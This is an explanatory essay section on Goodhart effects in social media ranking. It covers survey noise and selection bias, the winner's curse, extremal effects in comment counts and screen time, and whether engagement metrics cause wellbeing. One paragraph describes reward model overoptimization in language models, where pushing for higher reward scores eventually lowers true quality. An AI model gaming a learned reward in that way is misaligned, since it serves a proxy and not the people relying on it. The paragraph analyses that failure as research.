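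Errors of this kind are systematic, so collecting more answers doesn't reduce them. Random errors tend to cancel, so the error they cause in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. If single answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 100 is typically off by 0.1 and the average of 10,000 by 0.01. But if the people who answer are half a point more positive than users as a whole, both averages will be about half a point too high.

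Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, for example, asks users in a survey, "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the options satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the question appears only after someone has watched for 7 seconds or reached the halfway point, so that the answer reflects a real viewing experience. This rule is sensible, but it excludes people who swipe away at once.

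Suppose 100 people see a video of a street fight, 60 of them swipe away within two seconds, and 30 of the remaining 40 are satisfied. A survey of those 40 people will show 75% satisfaction, although only 30% of the people who saw the video were satisfied. A bigger sample would make the 75% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 30%.

A systematic error affects ranking only if it differs between posts, so adding half a point to every video leaves the order unchanged. Kuaishou's rule favours videos that most people reject immediately and a few enjoy, so a system that ranked by the survey alone would select for them. But the company also uses behaviour such as watch time, which can partly make up for the missing answers.

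### Three questions about one video

The most detailed public test of item-level surveys comes from Meta. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, for a 2026 conference on web and social media) compares three survey questions in a video feed on a large platform. Users in 18 countries answered them between December 2024 and January 2025. Each question had five possible answers and appeared separately from the other two.

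Their Retentive Relevance question asks how likely someone is to return to the platform for more posts like this one. Interest Matching asks "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and Worth Your Time asks "Was this video worth your time?" Unlike Kuaishou's question, these could appear after a video the user had skipped. Bakhshi and colleagues also weighted the answers so that respondents resembled non-respondents in age, region, time on the platform and activity. Such weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as mood.

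Retentive Relevance had a correlation of 0.63 with Worth Your Time and 0.58 with Interest Matching. These figures are not directly comparable with 0.2, because Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each user's answers within a type of content, such as fashion or DIY, before correlating them. Averaging reduces random error, so single answers would agree less. For motivational, learning and DIY videos, Retentive Relevance correlated more strongly with Worth Your Time (0.69) than with Interest Matching (0.55), while for celebrities, technology and fashion it correlated more strongly with Interest Matching (0.65, against 0.51).

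The researchers then tried to predict whether each user would come back the next day. Their baseline model used 28 days of past engagement, same-day activity, details of the video and some demographic data. They added one survey answer at a time to see whether the predictions improved.

| Model | Survey answers collected | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
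| No survey | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With Retentive Relevance | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| With Interest Matching | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| With Worth Your Time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |

Worth Your Time added nothing, even though it had the most answers. One possible reason is that the question sets a low bar. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" in practice doesn't separate videos that were somewhat worth it from those that were very much worth it. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, the answer contains little information. YouTube has dealt with this by making most of the answer options superlatives, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

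But the result doesn't show that Worth Your Time is a poor measure of satisfaction. People can find a video well worth their time and still be too busy to come back the next day, and a question about returning has a natural advantage in predicting returns. Worth Your Time has also been useful for other purposes. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

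### From answers to a ranking

To use Retentive Relevance in the feed, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would give a positive answer about a video. They left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model worse. The system raised a video's score if the predicted probability was above 0.76, lowered it if the probability was below 0.38, and otherwise left it unchanged, which is a cautious way to use a noisy prediction. They chose the upper threshold so that 80% of boosted videos would get a positive answer, and the lower one so that 60% of demoted videos would get a negative answer. One boost in five and two demotions in five would still be mistakes.

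In a 14-day experiment, this raised the number of sessions per user by 0.030%, or three extra sessions for every 10,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004% to 0.056%. The rate of likes rose by 0.169 and skips fell by 0.188. Complaints changed more, with reported content down by 1.36, negative feedback down by 1.527 and "not interested" clicks down by 2.6. (Bakhshi and colleagues call all of these percentage changes in one place and percentage points in another; for sessions, only a percentage makes sense.)

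On a platform with billions of sessions, 0.030% is a lot of sessions but a very small change in any one person's habits, and nobody in the experiment answered a question about their wellbeing. The abstract of an earlier version, *Retentive Relevance* (2025), described the improvements in engagement and retention as "substantial". The conference version drops that word, mentions the 14 days, and includes the caveat that the results don't establish any longer-run value for users.

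Meta has also used the Interest Matching question to rank Facebook Reels, its short videos. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), 48.3% of the videos that the company's earlier rules identified as matching a user's interests did match, by the user's own account. A model trained on survey answers raised this precision to 63.2%. It also identified 66.1% of the videos that did match, up from 45.4%. The engineers reduced the five possible answers to two classes, partly to remove noise.

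In tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Selecting on predicted answers therefore improved the actual answers, as the formula predicts when the noise is well behaved. But the ratings measure the same thing that the model learned to predict, so they don't show whether anyone was better off for seeing more videos on their favourite subjects.

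Meta also reports better retention, without giving a figure, although Interest Matching did not improve next-day predictions in the study by Bakhshi and colleagues. These results are compatible because knowing whether one video matched someone's interests may do little to predict whether they will return the next day, while a feed full of matching videos could still make them somewhat more likely to return.

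*USM* (2024) describes another system, which predicts answers to in-feed surveys to limit unpleasant experiences, because users give far fewer negative signals than positive ones. Pinterest asks users about qualities such as "inspiration" and "personal relevance". According to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, it uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch and to diagnose problems, so the survey helps decide which ranking system people get.

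### The winner's curse

Noise causes the same regressional effect when a company chooses between ranking systems as when it ranks posts. The company tests many changes and launches those with the best results, but each result is the true effect of the change plus some luck in which users ended up in which group. The changes it launches have been lucky on average, so their measured effects tend to be larger than their true effects. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

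Suppose a team tests 100 changes to a feed and measures the effect of each on survey ratings. The true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1%, and the noise in each experiment has a standard deviation of 0.2%. The true effects account for 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04), or one fifth, of the variance in the results. If the team launches the ten changes with the best results, their measured effects will average about 0.39%, and the team can report a total gain of 3.9%. The real gain will be about one fifth of that, or 0.8%. Users still benefit, but comparing them with a holdout group will show the shortfall.

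Published results can have the same problem. Bakhshi and colleagues list the changes that were statistically significant in their experiment. The estimated change in sessions was 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026%, so with slightly less luck it would not have made the list. The true effect is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the reported one.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends splitting the data from each experiment, using one part to pick the winner and the other to measure its effect. This gives an unbiased estimate, because luck in the first part doesn't carry over to the second. Luck can still lead to the wrong choice, and will do so more often when the choice is based on half the data.

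### Shrinking, combining and collecting more

A simple way to correct for noise is shrinkage, which means pulling each score towards the average, with a stronger pull for noisier scores. Suppose posts' true ratings have an average of 4.0 and a variance of 0.1, and single answers about the same post have a variance of 1. One post has four answers that average 4.8, and another has 400 that average 4.5. Shrinkage keeps only 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1/4), or 29%, of the first post's distance from the average, so its rating falls to 4.23. It keeps 98% of the second post's distance, so that rating falls only to 4.49. The post with more answers now ranks higher.

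If all scores are equally noisy, however, shrinkage moves them all by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The platform no longer overestimates its highest-scoring posts, but it still shows the same ones. The outputs of a well-calibrated prediction model are already shrunk in this way, and their correlation with the answers is still 0.2.

Combining several measures can improve the choice of posts. If four proxies each correlate 0.2 with users' answers and have independent errors, their average correlates 0.38 with the answers, and the gain among the top 1% of posts rises from 0.53 to about 1.0 standard deviations. But if the proxies share some of their errors, so that they correlate 0.5 with one another, their average correlates only 0.25 with the answers and the gain is 0.67.

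Platforms will struggle to get truly independent measures. The models for both Retentive Relevance and Interest Matching take the platform's existing predictions of likes, comments and other behaviour as inputs, so a mistake in those predictions can affect both. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining proxies to weaken Goodhart's law, but they leave how to do this to future work.

The remaining option is to collect more answers. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those produce an answer, so it gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Li and colleagues say that asking more often would interrupt people, and a survey that annoys users may change the satisfaction it is supposed to measure. More answers would reduce random error and help train better models, but they would still leave out people who swipe away before the question appears.

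Even a perfect model could only predict what people would have answered. In the example at the start of this section, perfect predictions would raise the wellbeing gain among the top 1% of posts from 0.27 to 1.33 standard deviations. This fivefold improvement is a good argument for investing in surveys, but 1.33 is only half of what the platform could achieve if it could observe each post's effect on wellbeing directly. Collecting more answers to the same question would not close that gap.

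## Extremal effects: posts and habits at the far end of the scale

Even a platform with error-free measurements can go wrong if it picks posts far outside the range in which it learned what the measurements mean. Twenty comments under a friend's post usually mean that people care about her news. The 16,000 comments on BuzzFeed's list about white people don't necessarily mean that people cared 800 times as much.

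### A curve that looks like a straight line

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of the extremal effect. In *model insufficiency*, the relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but the formula used to describe it is too simple, so it fits ordinary cases and fails in extreme ones. In a *change of regime*, the relation itself differs beyond some boundary, so a formula that is exactly right below the boundary is wrong above it. They give two examples from the weather. Wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. A wind gauge may also read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the damage looks out of proportion to the recorded wind.

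To see model insufficiency in numbers, let a thread with c comments be worth

value = c − c²/200

to the people who read it. The first comments come from friends with something to say, and later ones increasingly repeat them or start quarrels. Ten comments are worth 9.5 points and twenty are worth 18. A platform that had studied only threads of up to 20 comments would fit a straight line of about 0.9 points per comment, and within that range the line would never be wrong by more than a third of a point. But the value peaks at 50 points with 100 comments, returns to zero at 200 and is −150 at 300. The straight line gives that last thread about 270 points.

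Threads with 300 comments are rare. Suppose half of all threads reach 15 comments, and the share halves with every further 15. Then about one thread in 100 reaches 100 comments, and about one in a million reaches 300.

| Threads searched | Comments on the top thread (typical) | Value according to the straight line | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 45 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 180 | 0 |
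| 1,000,000 | 300 | 270 | −150 |

A ranker that sorts a million threads by number of comments puts the thread with 300 comments first, while an analyst who checks 1,000 of them at random has about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing it. Choosing from more threads helps up to about 100 threads and does harm beyond that. A feed of only friends' posts has far fewer than a million candidates per user, but a platform that also recommends strangers' posts can choose from millions.

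The regime could change on the same platform if threads stay among friends up to 40 comments and then spread to strangers. If each comment adds one point but the arrival of strangers subtracts 60, a thread with 40 comments is worth 40 points and one with 41 is worth −19.

Careful statistics can help with model insufficiency, because the relationship curves slightly even across short threads. If single ratings scatter around the true value by 10 points, the platform needs roughly 30,000 ratings of threads with 0 to 20 comments for an 80% chance of detecting the curve. With a change of regime, ratings of threads below the boundary would not show what happens above it, however many the platform collected.

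Heavy-tailed noise can also make quality fall among the highest scores, but the remedy in that case is to measure again. Recounting would not help in the comment example, because every count is correct and average value itself falls at high counts. Extremal effects can also do more damage. Independent noise leaves the selected posts no worse than average, whereas the thread with 300 comments is far below average. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify Goodhart effects by outcome, regardless of mechanism, and would call this one strong because the goal keeps falling as selection gets stricter.

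*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports this rise and fall in experiments with language models. The experiments used a "reward model", a program that learns from examples to score answers. Selecting answers with ever higher scores at first improved a separate "gold" score that stood in for true quality, and then made it worse. The paper attributes the reversal mainly to extremal effects. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the reward model may give longer answers higher scores at any length.

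### Evidence from the most popular posts

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". According to an internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues quote, posts with very high reach, especially those in the top 1 to 2%, got fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than average. Some employees said the result alarmed them (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020, *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*).

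The result is consistent with an extremal effect but doesn't prove one. The quoted sentence gives no effect sizes and leaves out posts in the middle of the range, where an extremal effect would require greater reach to go with better answers, or at least no worse ones. Reach also isn't quite the proxy, because a post with many likes and comments need not have wide reach. Facebook (2020) pointed out in *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?* that the ranking also uses other information, such as survey results. Former employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. The answers may not reflect people's own experience of a post, since someone can think it is bad for the world and still have enjoyed arguing about it with a relative.

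It is important to check the middle of the range because some proxies are bad throughout. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports an average of 2,924 reactions per Facebook post for low-quality news outlets, 1,433 for medium-quality ones and 915 for high-quality ones. If a platform used reactions as a proxy for news quality, the average score would fall at each step up in quality. Reactions would then be a poor proxy, but this would not be a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because there was no useful relation for optimisation to destroy.

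In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg described something closer to an extremal effect. Cunningham and colleagues quote him as writing that people engage more with content as it gets close to the line of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." His examples were revealing photos and offensive posts that fall short of hate speech. He also wrote that the pattern seemed to appear wherever Facebook drew the line, which suggests that the line itself doesn't cause it. If interest grows with how provocative a post is, and Facebook removes everything beyond some point, the most engaging posts left will always be the ones just short of that point. Zuckerberg gave no figures, but he had little reason to invent a finding that made his own ranking system look bad.

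The most detailed public evidence is about political posts. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They divided the posts into eight sets by platform (Facebook or Twitter), political side and type of account (news outlet or politician). In each post they counted emotional words, words that referred to the author's own side, and words that referred to the other side, such as the names of its politicians or labels like "leftist". Then they estimated how the number of shares changed with each additional word of each type, controlling for the account's follower count and whether the post had a link, photo or video.

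| One more word of this kind | Change in shares or retweets |
|---|---|
| About the other side | +67% |
| About the author's own side | +5% (not statistically significant) |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral emotion | +10% |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The figure for words about the other side was 41% among news outlets and 99% among politicians. Words about the other side also went with more comments and with about twice as many "angry" reactions. Because the regression works in percentages, the increases compound, and three such words would multiply shares by 1.67³, or about 4.7. (That calculation is itself an extrapolation, and the formula may fail for a post that names ten opponents.)

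These results describe what a ranker will find if it searches political posts for predicted shares and comments. They don't show that the posts were bad for readers, because Rathje and colleagues measured sharing and had no ratings of the posts' value. Rathje and colleagues cite other research in which people said they do not want politicians to express hostility towards the other party. The study is also correlational, covers only the United States in the years before the 2020 election, and cannot separate people's tastes from the effects of each platform's ranking.

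The predictors of engagement can also shift with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts around the attempted assassination of Donald Trump on 13 July 2024 and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race eight days later. Hostility towards the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement, but right after these events, expressions of solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive. The relationship a model learned in an ordinary month could therefore change after a crisis, even if the platform selects posts just as strongly as before.

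### Posts that a feed has already selected

Most of this evidence comes from posts that people saw in ranked feeds, and ranking can make quality and engagement appear negatively related when they are not.

Suppose a feed has 100 posts it could show a user. Half are good and half are bad, and half of each kind are likely to draw comments, so quality and engagement are unrelated. The feed gives posts credit for both, and it hides only the bad posts that are unlikely to draw comments.

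| | Likely to draw comments | Unlikely to draw comments |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 25 shown | 25 shown |
| Bad | 25 shown | 25 hidden |

The feed shows posts that are likely to draw comments whatever their quality, but it shows other posts only if they are good. Among the posts the user sees, half of those likely to draw comments are good, and all the others are good. An analyst who saw only these 75 posts would find a correlation of −0.5 between quality and engagement and might wrongly conclude that comments are a sign of bad content.

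This could explain part of Facebook's finding on reach, since the company surveyed people about posts they had seen and its ranking included quality terms. In the example, the posts likely to draw comments are worse than the average post shown (50% good, against 67%), but no worse than the average of all 100 posts. Facebook could therefore have tested this explanation by asking people to rate a random sample of all available posts, including those ranked too low to be seen. If the posts with the highest reach had still come out below average, this kind of selection could not have been the whole explanation.

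Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one doesn't solve the problem. In the 2020 tests of chronological feeds, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove ranking by engagement favours trustworthy sources, because the chronological feeds also lacked the quality terms usually included in the ranking.

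Participants in their workshop, some of whom had access to data that outsiders lack, nevertheless thought the evidence was often sufficient to infer a real negative relation. They found the relation strongest for posts that had passed through many reshares or that were predicted to get many reactions further down the chain, which Facebook's "downstream MSI" rewarded.

### Hours of use and wellbeing

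People may also reach a point where more is worse. An hour of messaging friends can be good for a teenager, but six hours need not be six times as good, and the extra five hours have to come from sleep, homework or seeing the same friends in person.

Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein tested this idea in 2017 in *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis*, using answers from 120,115 English 15-year-olds and an analysis plan published in advance. Wellbeing rose with screen time up to a point and then fell. They described this relation with a quadratic function, the same kind of curve as in the comment example. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teens Unlikely to Be Harmed by Moderate Digital Screen Use*, wellbeing on weekdays was highest at about 1 hour 40 minutes of video games, 1 hour 57 minutes of smartphone use, 3 hours 41 minutes of watching videos or 4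 hours 17 minutes on a computer. At weekends, most of the peaks came at higher amounts of use. The decline beyond the peak was small. Screen time past that point had a negative link to wellbeing only a third as strong as the positive link for eating breakfast or sleeping regularly.

A quadratic curve always turns somewhere, so fitting one to a relation that only levels off can show a decline that isn't there. Later studies have found different shapes for the relation. In *Associations between screen time and lower psychological well-being among children and adolescents*, Twenge and Campbell (2018) used a random sample of 40,337 Americans aged 2 to 17 and found lower wellbeing with every additional hour of daily screen time after the first. Among those aged 14 to 17, people who spent seven or more hours a day on screens were 2.39 times as likely to have ever been diagnosed with depression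 as those who spent one hour (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 3.70).

Researchers also dispute whether such differences are large. Amy Orben and Przybylski had argued from time diaries that there is no meaningful link between screen time and wellbeing. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, replied that twice as many heavy users of social media as light users in the main dataset were depressed. They objected, among other things, to the use of a linear correlation, which can hide a curved relationship. In the comment example, if threads were spread evenly between 0 and 200 comments, the correlation between comments and value would be exactly zero, even though the number of comments entirely determines the value.

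Both sides can also be describing the same data. If a tenth of teenagers are heavy users, and 10% of them are depressed compared with 5% of everyone else, heavy users have twice the rate of depression. Yet the correlation is only about 0.07, and heavy use accounts for less than half a percent of the variance in depression. Whether that counts as small depends on whether one is concerned with the average teenager or with the heaviest users, who are the group that matters for an extremal effect.

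The newest studies give the reversal less support. In 2025, *Types of Adolescent Screen Use and Positive Wellbeing* tested for it in several ways, including squared terms and a comparison of low, middle and high users, and found little sign of a best amount of use for any screen activity. More time on games and videos was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. *Survey Showed That Limiting Daily Screen Time Could Help*, a 2026 study of children aged 8 to 17, favours daily limits, but it also cites a review that found small to negligible links between screen time and mental health over time. Tracking people over time matters because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones, and a single survey can't show whether the screen time or the unhappiness came first.

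There is less evidence on contact with other people than on hours. *The mediating role of social media disorder* cites a study in which both inactive and "problematic" users of social media reported lower life satisfaction and less support from peers than active users. That looks like a curve with a peak in the middle, but problematic use doesn't simply mean having many contacts. Surveys on connection are often too coarse to show a reversal. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), for example, asks whether people have had "a meaningful connection with others" on a platform in the last two weeks. The options are yes, no and not sure, so someone who had one good conversation would give the same answer as someone who had fifty.

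If the benefit of use peaks at some point, total time is a bad metric even when every minute is counted correctly. Suppose h hours of use a day give a benefit of h − h²/4, which peaks at two hours. Two people who each spend two hours get a benefit of 1 each. If one spends four hours and the other spends none, neither gets any benefit. The platform records a total of four hours in both cases.

### Caps, logarithms and zero weights

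Facebook's scores for posts had no upper limit. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, which summarises the Washington Post's analysis of leaked documents, an average post scored a few hundred points, but scores could reach a billion or more. Facebook cut the scores of posts it considered harmful by 50 to 90%. A post with a billion points still has 100 million after a 90% cut, so the penalty was least effective against the posts with the highest scores.

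A cap deals with this. Facebook had multiplied the scores of live videos by up to 600, and after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 it capped the multiplier at 60. In the comment example, a platform could stop counting at 100 comments per thread. All longer threads would then tie for first place, and one picked at random would be worth about 45 points on average, compared with −150 for the longest thread.

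The cap is hard to choose because data on ordinary threads don't show where the peak is. A cap of 20 comments would bring the average pick down to about 31 points, and a cap of 200 would bring it to about −26. Setting the cap too low is much safer in this example than setting it too high, but a low cap hides the real difference between a thread with 20 comments and a better one with 90.

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a similar remedy, which is to optimise less hard by choosing at random among options that are good enough. This makes extreme choices unlikely. They add that the approach "leaves a lot to be desired". One obvious drawback is that it also passes over extremely good posts.

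Taking the logarithm of the comment count is a gentler method that shrinks large differences. In base 2, a thread with 300 comments scores about 8.2 and a thread with 20 scores 4.3. If the platform ranks by comments alone, the order stays the same. The logarithm helps only when the formula has other terms, such as a predicted survey answer, which can make up a gap of 4 points but not one of 280. The drawback is that going from one comment to two now adds as much as going from 100 to 200, so chance has a larger influence on the ranking of small posts.

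A platform can also stop using the proxy where it works worst. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank civic posts, and two other platforms at the workshop said they modify their ranking for civic and health content. This gives up the useful part of the curve along with the harmful part, so a calm discussion of a school budget loses its boost too. It also requires a classifier that recognises the topic, and Facebook staff knew theirs missed much civic content in many of the countries they considered most at risk.

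Facebook also trained a model on the "bad for the world" answers and demoted posts that the model predicted users would rate that way. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. This doesn't prove that the bad posts kept them coming back, because replacing any top-ranked posts with lower-ranked ones might have had the same effect. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but neither sessions nor time spent fell. Rathje and colleagues write that Facebook chose not to approve the feature, but the article they cite, by Roose and colleagues, reports that Facebook approved the weaker version.

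## Causal effects: signs of connection that do not produce it

A cap limits how much a long thread can add to the metric, but it doesn't help if comments weren't the source of the benefit. People who often write to their friends may be happier because they have good friends. If a platform then gets everyone to write more, people will send more messages without any change in their friendships.

### Three places to intervene

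Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three causal effects by what the regulator acts on.

A platform can act on a *shared cause* of the goal and the metric. Close friendships make people happier and lead them to comment more. If a platform could make everyone's friendships equally close, perhaps by helping friends meet in person, both comments and wellbeing would rise. But the remaining differences in how much people comment would come from things like typing speed, so comments would no longer show who is happy. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which weakens the correlation between pupils' scores on two tests. The pupils may well be better off, but the weaker correlation is a problem if the teacher keeps using one score to predict the other.

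A platform can act on an *intermediate step* between the goal and the metric. Being close to someone helps you remember their birthday, and remembering it leads you to send a greeting. If the platform reminds all of a person's contacts, everyone remembers and more greetings arrive, but nobody is any closer, and a greeting no longer shows who would have remembered without help.

A platform can also act on the metric itself, for example by offering ready-made comments such as "Congratulations!" that users can post with one tap. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which adds nothing to their learning and makes the grades less useful as a measure of it.

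All of this can happen even when a company understands the causes. It may know that birthday reminders bring nobody closer and send them anyway because users like them. It makes a mistake when it counts the extra greetings as extra closeness.

### Watching the correlation

A company might hope to catch a causal effect by checking from time to time that its metric still correlates with survey answers. A small model shows why this can fail. Let closeness to friends drive both comments and wellbeing:

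comments = closeness + noise₁

wellbeing = closeness + noise₂

Closeness and the two noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Comments and wellbeing then each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 1 ÷ √(2 × 2) = 0.5. Users who are 2 points above average on comments are typically 1 point above average on wellbeing, and an analyst might conclude that raising comments by 2 points would raise wellbeing by 1 point.

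| What the platform does | Average comments | Average wellbeing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prompts that add 2 points to everyone's comments | +2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Prompts that add 2 points on average but vary between users (variance 2) | +2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Raises everyone's closeness to 2 points above the old average | +2 | +2 | 0 |

The correlation doesn't change in the second row, even though the prompts achieved nothing. In the third row, the variance of comments grows to 4, so the correlation falls to 1 ÷ √(4 × 2), or about 0.35. It disappears in the last row, the only one in which users gain. A company that judged its actions by this correlation would keep the useless prompts and worry about the only action that helped users.

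The second row shows a Goodhart effect even though the correlation is intact, because the same number of comments now goes with lower wellbeing. Before the prompts, a user with 2 points of comments was typically 1 point happier than average, and now she is typically average. Anyone who still uses the old relationship to estimate wellbeing from comments will overestimate it by 1 point.

### More comments, less wellbeing

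The prompts in the table at least do no harm. In a worse case, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a stand-in measure that is correlated with better outcomes, but the treatment still leaves people worse off.

A user might get 20 friendly comments a month, worth +1 each to her wellbeing, and 4 hostile ones, worth −0.5 each, for a total of 18 points. A new ranking brings her 2 more friendly comments and 10 more hostile ones. The metric, her comment count, rises by 12, while her wellbeing changes by 2 × 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −3. Her average comment still has positive value (15 points from 36 comments), so users with many comments can still be happier than users with few. But the decision to launch the new ranking should depend only on the added comments, which are worth −0.25 each on average.

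Hostile comments do not clearly harm the people who read them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, gave desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit a browser extension. For a random 60% of them, it hid posts and comments that at least a third of readers would probably call toxic. For the others, it hid nothing or hid items at random. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher among people with less toxic feeds, and loneliness was 0.34 higher. Hiding random items had no such effect.

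The researchers suggest that quarrels also show people what their friends care about, so hiding them leaves people feeling cut off. Consistent with this, the effect was larger for people whose feeds had more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics. But the main analysis covers only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and the 95% confidence interval for symptoms runs from about 0.05 to 0.25. If the result holds up, the −0.5 in the example has the wrong sign for some readers. Even then, it wouldn't show that adding hostile comments helps people, because the extension only removed such comments.

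### The argument for ranking by interaction

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, call Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions metric "an explicit proxy for well-being". Spelled out, the argument for ranking by it needs four premises:

1. People who interact more with their friends online fare better.
2. They fare better because of the interaction.
3. The comments and messages that a ranking change adds are interactions of that kind.
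4. The gain is large enough to matter.

Facebook had some evidence that people who interact more fare better. Moira Burke, a data scientist at the company, and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University followed 1,910 users for *The Relationship Between Facebook Use and Well‐Being Depends on Communication Type* (2016). According to Carnegie Mellon University, participants answered a survey every month for three months, and the researchers matched the answers with records of each person's Facebook activity from the month before. Wellbeing improved when close friends had written to someone personally. It did not improve with likes or with reading what friends had posted to a wide audience, according to Collins in *How Friends Make Us Happy on Facebook*.

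The metric's weights partly follow this finding. A significant comment earned 30 times as many points as a like, and closeness raised the score. But arguments between strangers under a news story also earned points, and Burke and Kraut found no benefit from anything like that. Facebook's *Online or offline connecting with close friends improves well being* (2016), which reviews two studies fifteen years apart, also reports that talking with strangers was not associated with better wellbeing. It describes all the effects as "pretty small".

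The wider literature gives less support. Researchers usually contrast active use, such as posting and messaging, with passive use, such as scrolling. *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being* reviews 40 survey studies, which measured the two in 36 different ways. Most of the studies did not support the claim that active use goes with higher wellbeing and passive use with lower. *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health* (Godard and Holtzman, 2023) combined 141 studies of about 145,000 people. Most of the 897 correlations were below 0.10 in either direction, and a correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the differences between people. Passive use was associated with worse emotional outcomes in general, though not within social media groups.

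These results can be reconciled with Burke and Kraut's. "Active use" includes both a message to a sister and an insult to a stranger, so averaging the two could hide a real benefit from the message. The theory that friends' messages are good for people could therefore still be right, but this doesn't justify a metric that also grouped the two together, though with different weights.

### Whether interaction is the cause

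Burke and Kraut's method follows the same people from month to month, which deals with the simplest alternative explanation, that cheerful people use Facebook more. But it can't exclude a shared cause that changes from month to month. For example, someone who has a baby or gets engaged will probably be happier that month and also get a lot of personal messages.

Burke and Kraut (2014) looked at friendships more directly in *Growing Closer on Facebook*, asking 3,649 users about their relationships with 26,134 friends. Pairs who communicated on the site tended to grow closer, even after the researchers controlled for contact in person, by phone and by email. This is the best evidence that the communication the metric counts is related to connection. But it has the same weakness, because two people who are becoming friends will write to each other more.

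Experiments avoid this problem, but the early ones were small. In a 2013 study, Fenne große Deters and Matthias Mehl asked students to post more status updates than usual for a week and reported that they became less lonely. The benefit didn't depend on whether friends replied. In a 2015 study, Philippe Verduyn and colleagues had students spend ten minutes on Facebook in a laboratory. Those who only looked at other people's posts felt worse by the end of the day, and those who posted and chatted felt about the same as before.

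Neither result supports the metric very well. If posting helps regardless of the replies, Facebook would do better to count posts than comments. If active use leaves people no better or worse off, the benefit comes from less scrolling, which a company could also achieve by showing people less content.

A further problem is that ranking adds comments people would not otherwise have written. Some of these may be as good as any others. If a ranking change puts a post about your move to a new town at the top of an old friend's feed and she writes to you, you get the same words as if she had looked you up. But ranking posts by predicted comments favors whichever posts draw comments most easily, and for publishers such as BuzzFeed those were often posts that people argued about. Studies of the messages friends already send each other can't show how valuable the extra ones are.

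### People who left Facebook

Researchers have tested the effect of using Facebook by paying or asking people to stop. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) had people deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and, as Stray and colleagues note, they spent more time with other people offline. In a later experiment by Allcott and colleagues (2025), before the 2020 election, an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by about 0.06 standard deviations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who collect these figures, also cite a study by Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022), which found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

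Court filings by school districts suing Meta describe Project Mercury, a 2020 study the company ran with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025). The filings allege that Meta then called off further work, although staff privately considered the findings valid. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study was only a pilot and showed only that people who already thought Facebook harmed them felt better after quitting. IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026) quotes him and reports that most of the documents are still not public. Neither article gives an effect size.

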